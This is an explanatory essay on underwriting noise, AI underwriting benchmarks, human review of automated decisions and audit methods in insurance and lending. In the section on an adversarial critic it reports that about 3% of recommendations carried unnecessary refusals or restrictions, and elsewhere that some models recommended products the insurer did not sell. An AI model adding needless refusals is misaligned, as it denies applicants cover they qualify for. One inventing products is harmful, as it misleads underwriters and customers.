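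In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman said there were about 50 underwriters, who specialised in insuring financial firms against fraud. None of these accounts names the insurer or lists the individual premiums, so readers cannot tell whether a few eccentric underwriters caused much of the disagreement. The figures also vary between accounts. In the interview, Kahneman gave 50% for the underwriters and 58% for the company's claims staff, but the book gives 43% for the claims staff. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, he called the book "premature" because he had not had the usual fifteen years to research the subject.

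The audit is still good evidence that specialists can disagree far more than their managers think, but it is weaker evidence about simple business. Two underwriters who price the same bakery from the same rate table both start at 40 cents per $100, and can differ only over the class and adjustments such as the 10% for old wiring.

Disagreement among underwriters costs an insurer money even when their average quote is right, as Sibony points out in Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*. Suppose the right premium is $10,000, and half of the underwriters quote $7,250 and half $12,750. Customers quoted the high price will tend to buy elsewhere, leaving the insurer with policies priced $2,750 too low. One executive at the audited company estimated the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars.

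A consistent system would avoid this cost, but it could have another fault. Statisticians divide error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise here is the standard deviation of the errors. If underwriters' quotes are right on average but have a standard deviation of 40% of the correct price, their mean squared error is 0.16. A system that always quotes 20% too little has a mean squared error of 0.04, a quarter as large, yet it underprices every policy it sells. An insurer should therefore give bias more weight than mean squared error does, especially when one system decides every case.

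Kahneman and colleagues report that algorithms were more accurate than professionals in about half of several hundred contests and roughly tied with them in the rest. The tasks included predicting how long cancer patients would live. Kahneman and colleagues add that algorithms are less practical when the inputs are idiosyncratic or the decision depends on negotiation. Specialty insurance often has both features, so the business in which the audit found so much noise is also hard to reduce to a formula.

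### Language models on underwriting tasks

A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Language models can handle unusual inputs, but their answers may vary between runs, so an insurer has to test both their accuracy and their consistency. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) presents UNDERWRITE, a test that measures both. The researchers work at Snorkel AI, which supplies data for developing AI models.

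In UNDERWRITE, an AI agent assists an underwriter at a fictional insurer of small businesses. In six types of task, the agent must say whether the insurer wants this kind of applicant, whether the applicant counts as a small business, which industry code fits it, which other products to offer, what policy limits to propose, and what deductibles to propose. The agent can read the insurer's written guidelines and query a database of nine tables. Dsouza and colleagues made some of the tools overlap and stored the table descriptions separately, because real company systems are untidy.

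Suppose the underwriter wants to know whether the bakery applying for insurance is a small business. The agent has to find the bakery's industry code in the 2022 list and use two more tables to convert it to the 2012 version. A government table then gives the size threshold for that code, in either revenue or number of employees. If the threshold is in revenue and the file doesn't include the bakery's revenue, the agent has to ask for it.

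A second language model, GPT-4.1, plays the underwriter. It is instructed to give at most two facts about the applicant per reply, so an agent that asks poor questions gets little information. GPT-4.1 also generated the fictional applicants. Chartered underwriters reviewed the tasks, the guidelines and the simulated underwriter, and all 300 tasks in the final set are ones they accepted as realistic. Another model marks each answer against a reference answer, and its marks matched a human marker's more than 95% of the time.

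| Model | Correct answers (%) | Tasks left unfinished (%) | Questions the underwriter could not answer (per task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.3 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4 | 83.3 | 9.3 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73.7 | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 73.3 | 0.0 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 0.3 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 71.7 | 0.0 | 0.27 |
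| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0 | 14.3 | 1.13 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 56.7 | 24.0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.0 | 1.0 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.48 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 0.29 |

Dsouza and colleagues give the top score as 90.3% in their table and 88.3% in their text, but the ranking is the same either way. Some low scores reflect errors in carrying out the task more than bad judgement. Kimi K2 failed to finish 24% of its tasks, mostly because it sent computer code to the underwriter. Even the three most accurate models made a mistake with a tool in 20% to 40% of conversations. Better models were more likely to correct the mistake by repeating the step.

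The invented facts are more worrying. In 58% to 66% of product recommendation cases, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano recommended products that the insurer did not sell. These were real kinds of insurance that many other insurers offer, such as equipment breakdown cover. The models apparently relied on industry knowledge from their training instead of the guidelines they were given. The three most accurate models seldom made this mistake.

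Dsouza and colleagues also asked the two best models, without access to the insurer's documents, to rate how surprising each reference answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost every time when the answer was unsurprising and 66% of the time when it was most surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. A weaker model is therefore most likely to make mistakes on an insurer's own rules, and a test of general insurance knowledge would not reveal them.

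All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. Even scores of 100% would leave two gaps in the comparison with people. No underwriters took the test, so nobody knows whether 90% is better or worse than a person would do. None of the six tasks involves setting a premium, which is where the noise audit found such large differences between people.

### Getting it right every time

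An average score of 90% could mean that a model always gets the same 10% of tasks wrong, or that it gets every task wrong one time in ten. To distinguish these cases, researchers run each task several times and count it as a success only if every run succeeds. They call the result pass^k, where k is the number of runs. If each run has a 95% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is:

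0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Dsouza and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to four times on each task, and correctness fell by roughly 20%. If GPT-5's runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, its score would have fallen much further, from 83% to 48%. The model must therefore have been reliable on many tasks and inconsistent on others. For example, a model that is always right on 80 of 100 tasks and right half the time on the other 20 averages 90%, and it succeeds four times in a row on about 81%.

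Requiring four correct answers on the same case is useful even though an applicant usually applies only once. An erratic system treats two identical bakeries differently, the same fault Kahneman found in underwriters. A broker could also resubmit a refused application with a word changed and hope for a better answer. Inconsistency in underwriters is hard to compare with inconsistency in AI systems, because the noise audit measured differences in dollars while pass^k counts right and wrong answers.

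An insurer can run each application through the system four times and refer those with differing answers to an underwriter, who will then see many of the cases the system judges inconsistently. This won't catch applications that the system misjudges the same way every time.

### Adding a critic

AIG plans to use critic agents to challenge its underwriters. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) reports a test of a critic that challenges another agent's recommendation before an underwriter sees it. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first agent reads the submission and drafts a recommendation, and the critic checks every stated fact against the documents and guidelines. The first agent revises its draft once, and a person makes the decision.

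In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first agent missed the discrepancy and recommended cover at standard restaurant rates. After the critic pointed it out, the agent made its recommendation conditional on finding out about the bar.

Roy and Singh used 500 cases from a Snorkel AI data set and rated 100 as simple, 250 as medium and 150 as complex. The critic raised accuracy from 92% to 96% and cut the share of cases with invented content from 11.3% to 3.8%. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99% on simple cases and from 85% to 93% on complex ones. With the critic, the system would have wrongly accepted 5 risky applicants, down from 18. The critic added about five minutes and 26 cents per case.

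The critic was better at finding faults than at producing correct decisions. It caught 87% of genuine problems and the first agent fixed 91% of those, so together they resolved about 79%. If wrong decisions had fallen by the same proportion, fewer than 2% of decisions would still have been wrong, but 4% were. One reason may be that criticism makes an agent too cautious, since about 3% of its recommendations contained an unnecessary refusal or restriction. Two copies of the same model can also miss the same problem. In one case, neither agent fully recognised that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule.

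The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Roy and Singh set human accuracy at 100% by definition, because a group of experienced underwriters had agreed on the correct answers, but they inconsistently give a human benchmark of 98% for complex cases. If individual underwriters disagree as much as the noise audit suggests, many would score below 100% against the group's answers, and some might score below the system. Roy and Singh did not report testing individual underwriters this way. They describe their results as an upper bound on what an insurer could expect, because the cases were tidier than real submissions.

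### Deciding without an underwriter

A system for straight-through processing must also recognise when it knows too little to decide. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) tested this at Brigham Young University in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*. They used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guidebook covering 127 types of small business, and created five applications for each type, 635 in all. A team that included students checked the applications and the correct decisions.

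The researchers compared three designs. In the simplest, one model reads the application and a fixed extract from the guidebook. The second uses retrieval, in which software first searches the guidebook for passages relevant to the application. The third divides the work among three agents. One decides whether the case is clear, another searches simulated outside records for missing facts, and the last checks rules that require several steps.

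For example, a grocer rents 12,000 square feet and uses the front half for groceries. The guidebook excludes grocery areas of 5,000 square feet or more. No document gives the size of the grocery area, so the system has to calculate that it is 6,000 square feet and reject the application. If neither the application nor the outside records show how much space the groceries take up, the right answer is to refer the case to a person. The scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newer of the two models tested.

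| Kind of application | One model (% correct) | With retrieval (% correct) | Three agents (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3 | 83.5 | 81.9 |
| Needs several steps of reasoning | 70.1 | 66.1 | 78.0 |
| Missing fact is in outside records | 80.3 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Missing fact is nowhere | 56.7 | 53.5 | 84.3 |
| All applications | 77.6 | 76.9 | 86.5 |

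Retrieval alone didn't help overall, but the three agents added about nine points. With GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, the three agents still scored 85.1%, so in this experiment the way the work was organised mattered more than which of the two models was used.

The last kind of application matters most for an insurer that wants to remove the underwriter. The best design decided about one in six of these cases when it should have referred them. It also got 18% of the open rule violations wrong, but the scores do not show how many of those it accepted and how many it referred. Accepting one could leave the insurer with a bad risk for a year, while referring one takes an underwriter a few minutes.

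The answer key has another weakness. Only 127 of the 635 applications deserved acceptance, and they were exactly the 127 that met every rule. A system that accepted those and rejected the rest would score 74%, only a few points below the single model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of whether a system can do a large part of an underwriter's job, which is accepting good risks that look doubtful at first, such as a grocer whose large shop turns out to have a small grocery area.

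Synthetic cases can be published and have known right answers, and Richardson and colleagues released theirs. But their applications follow five patterns, whereas a real file may contain three problems at once, or two records that contradict each other. A language model wrote the rules and the applications, and such text may be easier for another model to interpret than a hurried broker's email. The study can support a comparison of designs, which is how Richardson and colleagues present it. They say a real deployment would need calibration against underwriters' decisions.

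None of these three experiments reports how close a system came to the right premium. A Chinese benchmark comes a little closer, since its 14,430 questions include some on actuarial calculation. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language*, tested 11 models on it, and most scored below 40 out of 100 on the actuarial questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86. One small model scored 54 in a version that reasons step by step and 37 in a version that doesn't. Models may have improved a good deal on these questions since then, and an insurer would leave the arithmetic to its rating software anyway.

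### Agreement with experts and prediction of losses

All the scores above measure agreement with answers that experts or rules had set beforehand. That is a reasonable test of whether a system follows the guidelines, but the guidelines may be wrong. Suppose an insurer's experts believe that fryers cause most bakery fires, when old wiring causes more. They expect $3,000 a year in claims from a bakery with a fryer and new wiring, and $2,000 from one with old wiring and no fryer. The true figures are $2,000 for the first bakery and $3,000 for the second.

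A system that copies the experts scores 100% for agreement with them, even though it drives away the first bakery by charging too much and loses money on the second. The insurer should prefer a system that has learned the true risks from past claims, but that system scores zero because it disagrees with the experts on both bakeries.

Roy and Singh used the agreed view of several experts. Averaging independent judgements removes noise, but Kahneman told Contagious that it does not reduce bias. Ten underwriters who learned from the same manual will agree about fryers even if the manual is wrong about them. If the answer key comes from a single expert, it also contains noise, and even a perfect system cannot match someone whose judgement changes from day to day.

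Claims are the better standard, but they depend partly on luck, so an insurer can judge prices only over many policies. If one bakery in twenty makes a claim each year, an insurer needs more than 21,000 bakery-years of experience to reach the traditional threshold of 1,082 claims.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use old files with known claims outcomes. The insurer would remove the outcomes and the original prices, then give the same documents to several underwriters and to several runs of the system. Each side would set a risk class and a premium, with the same right to refer a case. The insurer would also need to hide names and places, because a language model's training data may include reports of some of the losses, such as a large fire.

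The insurer would then look at the files on which the underwriters and the system disagree, because the files on which they agree cannot show which is better. Suppose the underwriters predicted that 200 bakeries would average $2,000 each in annual claims, and the system predicted $2,600. If the claims averaged $2,500, the system was closer, though a single big fire could reverse the result. The repeated judgements would show how much each side varied on the same file. The insurer should also count wrong acceptances, wrong refusals and needless referrals separately, because they have different costs.

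Such a test would still leave out applicants whom the insurer originally declined, since it has no claims from them. It would also be expensive. Roy and Singh put the median time for manual underwriting at two hours per case, so three underwriters reading 600 files each would need 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. If the insurer drew the 600 files at random from a single year, they would contain only about 30 claims. To include more claims, the insurer could use every file with a claim and a smaller share of the rest, then give the claim-free files more weight in the results.

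An insurer that covers many small shops could afford this, and the cost is small compared with the losses that the executive in the noise audit described. An insurer of AI data centres has no archive of old claims to test the system against, so it would have to compare the system with experts. It should first find out how much those experts agree.

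## Whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Even an accurate system makes mistakes, and insurers usually rely on a person to catch them. Imsirovic told the NAIC group in August 2026 that when he asks insurers how they govern AI, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. The protection this gives depends on how well that person can tell the system's wrong outputs from its right ones.

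Reviewers can accept a wrong output, which is called automation bias, or reject a right one, which is called algorithm aversion. An underwriter shows automation bias by approving standard terms for a bakery because the system missed its fryer. Psychologists often use "algorithm aversion" more narrowly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, uses the term to mean discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the people available. For example, an underwriter who has seen the system miss one fryer might start adding 10% to every bakery quote it produces.

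Reviewers can accept the system's mistakes or override its correct decisions, and general warnings to trust it less, or more, tend to reduce one of these faults by increasing the other. Counting overrides doesn't show whether reviewers are doing well, so the useful studies measure how review affected the quality of the decisions.

### Lenders who could override a model

The best field evidence comes from lending. Like an underwriter, a loan officer decides whether to accept an applicant and on what terms, but lenders often discover a bad loan sooner than insurers discover a bad policy.

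A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, let an AI system decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then gave the final say back to people. A cap on interest rates had made it harder for the system to charge risky borrowers enough, so it was refusing too many of them. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines about 18,500 of the loans the company approved in 2024. For each application, the system recommended approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and made the decision.

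The system had recommended denying 61% of the loans the officers approved. On average, the officers lent 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the system had proposed 127,000 yuan at 18.2%.

Overall, these changes made little difference to profit. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the loan would have earned on the system's terms. The officers did better on 52% of the loans, but their average profit was lower by about 0.5% of the amount lent because their worst changes lost much more than their best ones gained. Even after the researchers capped extreme values, the worst result was a loss of 27% of the amount lent and the best was a gain of 11%.

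The estimate depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that borrowers would have drawn and repaid the system's smaller, more expensive loans in the same proportions. It also assigns the system a profit or loss on loans the system would have denied, and it leaves out applicants whom the officers refused. The study therefore can't show whether the lender would have earned more without any officers.

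The paper is more informative about when officers helped. They added more profit when their written comments contained information the system lacked, such as a son's willingness to help pay the interest. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. Fatigue during the busiest hours also did some harm, though less than unfamiliarity with the borrower's industry. Underwriters who have sales targets and deal directly with brokers face much the same pressures.

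An older experiment also suggests that people help most when they have information the system lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, gave half the lenders in a group a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, the added discretion was associated with a greater reduction in credit risk, especially for private clients with no social media accounts.

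People do worse when they have to combine many facts already on file. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, ran a randomised experiment in car lending. Algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than the human process and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, so the human underwriters did worse on the complex ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the underwriters' incentive to underprice loans to win business.

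This result complicates insurers' plans to automate easy cases and send hard ones to people. Referral makes more sense when a case is hard because information is missing than when it is hard because there are many figures to weigh. If nobody has recorded whether a factory's lacquer room has sprinklers, an underwriter can phone and ask, but a model should handle a case involving forty figures better than an underwriter does.

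In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) show how much value people can waste by giving too little weight to a good model. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, and paid them a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some participants had no AI help, some saw a model's risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold.

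Participants who saw a yes or no at a 50% threshold were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw the full score were only about 2 points more accurate, though by the researchers' figures ideal use of the score would have added about 12. However, the participants had no useful information that the model lacked, so their own judgement could add nothing. An underwriter who has spoken to the factory manager may have such information, and may then need to know how close the case was, which a plain yes or no does not show.

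Overrides can improve results when reviewers choose them well. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on loan evaluation with an already highly accurate model. Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of cases where evaluators corrected specific mistakes, while frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind each recommendation did not override much more often than the others, but they chose better cases because they could spot recommendations whose reasons contradicted each other. The lender rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

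In underwriting, a contradiction of this kind might occur when a system puts a bakery in its worst class and lists new wiring and the lack of a fryer among the reasons. Other errors produce no visible contradiction. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system's designers had programmed it for fairness.

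### Cigna's claim denials

The clearest insurance example of review in name only concerns claims, not underwriting. Cigna, a large US health insurer, has a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") that compares claims with the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. If a claim doesn't match, the system marks it for denial and a company doctor signs the denial.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

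One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Appeals would have exposed few such mistakes, since Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, which appears in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna said that the review takes place after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra even if it denies the claim, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".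 A matching list is much simpler than a language model, but a doctor who signs off after 1.2 seconds provides equally little oversight of either.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss and denied the rest, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. The judge refused to read that requirement as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on what the patients alleged, and no court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

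On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable in the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until January 11, 2027 to file its opposition. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna also faces a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

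### Where the missed errors are

An insurer can review cases far more carefully than this and still miss most of the system's errors. Suppose an underwriting system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, or 200. It refers 10% of the cases to underwriters, and these 1,000 cases contain 60% of the errors, or 120. The referrals are well targeted, since the error rate is 12% among them and below 1% among the other cases. The underwriters catch half of the 120 errors and miss 60. Another 80 errors are in cases that nobody reviews, so 140 of the 200 remain.

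If r is the share of errors in the referred cases and c is the share of those that reviewers catch, then:

errors left = 200 × (1 − r × c)

The table shows what happens if the insurer halves the shortfall in referral, halves the shortfall in review, or has underwriters check 500 randomly chosen unreferred cases.

| Change | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 140 |
| Better referral: referred cases contain 80% of the errors | 80 | 120 |
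| Better review: underwriters catch 75% of the errors they see | 90 | 110 |
| Sampling: underwriters also check 500 unreferred cases | about 62 | about 138 |
| Better referral and better review | 120 | 80 |

Better review helps most here because review is less accurate than referral. If reviewers already caught 80% of the errors they saw, raising referral accuracy by one point would help more than raising review accuracy by the same amount.

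Referring more cases may not help. If the system referred 2,000 cases containing 75% of the errors, but underwriters with half as much time per case caught only 35% of those errors, 148 errors would remain, more than before.

Algorithm aversion can also cancel the benefit of review. If underwriters wrongly reverse about 7% of the 880 referred cases that the system got right, they create as many errors as they correct.

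Sampling is useful mainly for finding errors with a common cause. It prevents few errors in the table because 500 random cases contain only four or five. But suppose half of the 80 unreferred errors occur because the system misreads the guideline on fryers. Underwriters reviewing the sample would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one of these. If they trace it to the misreading and correct the system, they prevent 40 errors in every later batch of 10,000, more than either better referral or better review prevents in the table. If the 80 errors have 80 separate causes, sampling remains the weakest of the three changes.

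### What a reviewer needs

Imsirovic suggested asking whether a reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question a result. The information has to include more than the system's own summary. In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, described in *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large volume of information and the machine's explanations. Explanations alone are less reliable. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had been given an explanation of the algorithm and had worked with it for several rounds.

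Review time is easy to check because the insurer's software records when an underwriter opens and closes each file. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 1,000 referred cases need about 333 hours. An insurer that budgets 50 hours allows only three minutes per file, so it can predict before the reviews begin that they will be poor.

A reviewer may be formally allowed to override a system but have good reason never to do so. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection publication, lists several mistaken assumptions about automated systems, including the belief that human operators have the authority to decide. One health insurance case shows how an employer can discourage disagreement with a system. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation each patient would need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial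 Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. An underwriter whose bonus depends on clearing referrals quickly faces milder pressure not to override the system.

Reviewers also have less reason to stay attentive as the system improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people put in less effort as AI quality rises, so people working with a very good system can get worse results than people working with a mediocre one. An underwriter who finds an error in one file in eight will keep looking, but if an upgrade reduces that to one in a hundred, careful reading will seem like a waste of time on most days.

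An insurer can counter this by planting test errors. It takes old files in which auditors found mistakes, changes the names, and mixes them in with the referred cases. Reviewers know that some files are tests but can't tell which ones, and the software stops any of them from becoming a real offer. Airport screeners are tested in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

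The results give an estimate of c. If a team catches 25 of 50 planted errors, its true rate probably lies between 36% and 64%. That is precise enough to show that a team is failing, but five planted errors per underwriter are too few to rank individuals. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Any reviewer who is paying attention will notice a bakery building valued at $8. A summary that omits the bakery's fryer is a better test, because reviewers have to read the inspection report to catch the omission.

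In a blind first judgement, the underwriter records a class and premium before seeing the system's answer. This prevents the answer from anchoring the underwriter's judgement, but it loses most of the time the system saves, so an insurer might require it for one referred file in ten. If underwriters agree with the system on 70% of files when they judge blind and on 97% when they see its answer first, they are deferring to it a good deal. Some of that deference may be sensible, because underwriters also disagree with one another when they judge independently. A senior underwriter could examine the files on which blind judgements differed from the system's to learn which were usually right.

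### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Insurers often have only the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change or reverse, and no data from planted errors or blind judgements. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewers are not checking it. Suppose two insurers each refer 1,000 cases, and reviewers at each correctly override 20 of them, or 2%. The first insurer's system made 25 mistakes in those cases, so its reviewers caught 80% of them. The second insurer's system made 120, so its reviewers caught 17%. If each insurer planted 50 errors, the first team should catch about 40 and the second about 8.

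A high override rate is no easier to interpret. The Zhejiang loan officers overrode the system constantly, and on average their overrides gained the lender nothing. Imsirovic said that insurers should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This test would expose an insurer whose reviewers never intervene, but an insurer could pass it by catching one mistake in a year. It would learn more if a senior panel, without seeing the outcome, decided again on samples of both the cases that reviewers changed and those they left alone.

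### When juniors no longer handle routine cases

Automation can also cut off the supply of experienced reviewers. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 decisions a year used to employ ten underwriters, each handling 1,000 files. If the system now refers only 1,000 files to underwriters, and each takes twice as long, the insurer needs two underwriters. Both can be experienced at first, but their successors will have had few routine files to learn from.

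Measurements of this loss of skill among underwriters are hard to find. PwC's *AI and the insurance workforce* describes AI collapsing layers of review and turning managers into "exception handlers", but it offers a consultancy's view of how jobs are changing and does not measure skill.

Lending offers some indirect evidence that reviewers' experience matters. When the Zhejiang lender brought people back after more than two years of automated decisions, it hired new loan officers rather than using those who had made its decisions before 2021. Chen and colleagues left the first half-year out of their study because the officers probably needed time to learn to work with the system's recommendations. The later finding that officers added less profit in industries they didn't know also suggests this.

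In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong, participants with less time in the industry were less accurate without AI and improved more with it. They may have been more willing to follow the model because they had fewer rules of thumb of their own. This helped in a test where people had nothing useful to add. In an underwriting department, the people most willing to accept the system's answer could also be the least able to see when it is wrong.

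An insurer could keep some routine work for training. If trainees decided one in twenty of the 9,000 unreferred files before seeing the system's answer, they would handle 450 a year, which would take 300 hours at 40 minutes each. The insurer would also get a blind check on cases that nobody otherwise reviews. Many of the disagreements would be the trainees' own mistakes, so a senior underwriter would have to settle them. If trainees disagreed with the system on a fifth of the files, the senior underwriter would have 90 cases a year to settle.

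## Finding wrong decisions before the claims arrive

A reviewer can see that a decision looks wrong, but an insurer learns what a risk really cost only from claims, and in life insurance those come slowly. Suppose an insurer sells 20,000 policies a year through a new automated process, to healthy people of whom one in 2,000 dies each year. In the first year it pays about ten claims. If the process lets in enough bad risks to raise mortality by 15%, it pays eleven or twelve, and luck alone often moves the total by three. For a 15% excess to amount to two standard errors, the insurer needs about 178 claims:

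(2 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 178

The insurer will reach that point in the sixth year, after selling more than 100,000 policies under rules it has probably changed several times. The reinsurer SCOR's *Monitoring the Performance of Accelerated Underwriting* cites a similar estimate from the Society of Actuaries, of two to ten years or perhaps longer before insurers have credible mortality data.

Claims also come only from people the insurer accepted, so they never show that a refused applicant was a good risk, as with the roofs discussed earlier. *Surprise Findings*, from the reinsurer PartnerRe, reports that life insurers do not track the people they decline. Claims would therefore be an incomplete test even if an insurer could wait for them.

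### The longest trial so far

US life insurers have faced this problem since about 2012, when the first accelerated underwriting programmes appeared. Most programmes started in 2017 or 2018, and their customers were mainly younger people in good health, few of whom have died. Covid-19 then distorted the mortality figures. Some insurers can't identify accelerated policies in their claims systems, according to Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus*. In July 2026, *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) described credible claims experience as still emerging. Hu and Kocisak work at RGA, a large US life reinsurer.

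Life insurers therefore audit the decisions instead of waiting for deaths, and they have audited quick acceptance for longer and on a larger scale than any other part of insurance. However, an underwriter still looks at most accelerated files. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends*, a 2024 survey of 27 insurers, found that the average share accelerated with no human review was 11%. The insurers expected to underwrite 49% of their life business without human review by 2030.

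The audits show what happens when insurers accept people on less evidence, usually with both rules and an underwriter involved in the decision. They don't separate the software's mistakes from the underwriter's. An insurer could do that by recording who or what made each decision, as Swiss Re recommends.

### How a random holdout works

The system has checked the prescriptions and driving record of the 38-year-old who wants $500,000 of cover, and it would offer her a preferred class without tests. For a random holdout, the insurer's software selects her before she receives that offer and stores the class the system chose. The insurer then asks her for a medical exam and for blood and urine samples, and an underwriter uses the full evidence to assign the class she is offered. If the lab finds cotinine, a trace of nicotine, the insurer learns that the system would have sold a smoker a non-smoker's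 policy.

If the software draws its random sample from everyone who applies, the sample will include people whom the rules would have sent for tests anyway. *Random holdouts*, from Munich Re's Canadian business, recommends drawing only from cases that the system would have accepted after all its rules have run. The sample then shows the errors that the rules failed to stop, but not how well each rule works or whether the system turns away people it should accept.

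Holdouts are unpopular because an applicant who expected an answer in minutes has to see a nurse, and an agent may lose the sale. Even so, 59% of the insurers in Gen Re's 2025 survey used them, and those that could give a figure held out an average of 9% of applications. New programmes often start with a much higher share, sometimes auditing every case, and reduce it as results come in.

Some applicants withdraw when the insurer asks for tests. The average withdrawal rate in an earlier Munich Re survey was 10%, and Swiss Re has seen rates from 10% to well over 30%. Some of these people dislike needles, but others have something to hide. Suppose an insurer holds out 1,000 applicants for full underwriting, which would decline 20 of them. If 150 withdraw, including 12 of those 20, the insurer finds 8 declines among the remaining 850. It will estimate the decline rate at 0.9% when the true rate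 is 2%. Among the applicants it didn't hold out, people like those 12 will get policies.

A second bias arises because people answer health questions more truthfully when they think a test may follow, which actuaries call the sentinel effect. This helps the insurer, but it means a holdout measures the programme under conditions where applicants think they may be tested. If good results lead the insurer to cut holdouts from 10% to 1%, agents will notice, and the old results may no longer apply. An applicant who misstated her weight may also correct it once she knows a nurse is coming, and the insurer will miss the error unless it kept her first answer.

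The same effect biases a cheaper test. Before launch, insurers often run the new rules on old, fully underwritten files to see how many people the rules would have put in the wrong class. Morant (2019) points out in *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting* that those applicants knew they would have to give blood, so they had more reason to tell the truth than applicants under the new rules will. Nagel (2024), in the PartnerRe study *Decline Mortality*, confirms that later audits have often found more serious misclassification than the old files suggested. Many insurers had worried mostly about hidden smoking and were surprised by how many people understated their weight.

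### How a post-issue audit works

With post-issue audits, the 38-year-old gets her policy at once. Some time later, the insurer picks her at random and asks her doctor for a statement, or buys her electronic health record. An underwriter reads the statement or record and assigns a class as if she were applying for the first time. If either one reveals a serious lie, the insurer can usually cancel the policy during its first two years.

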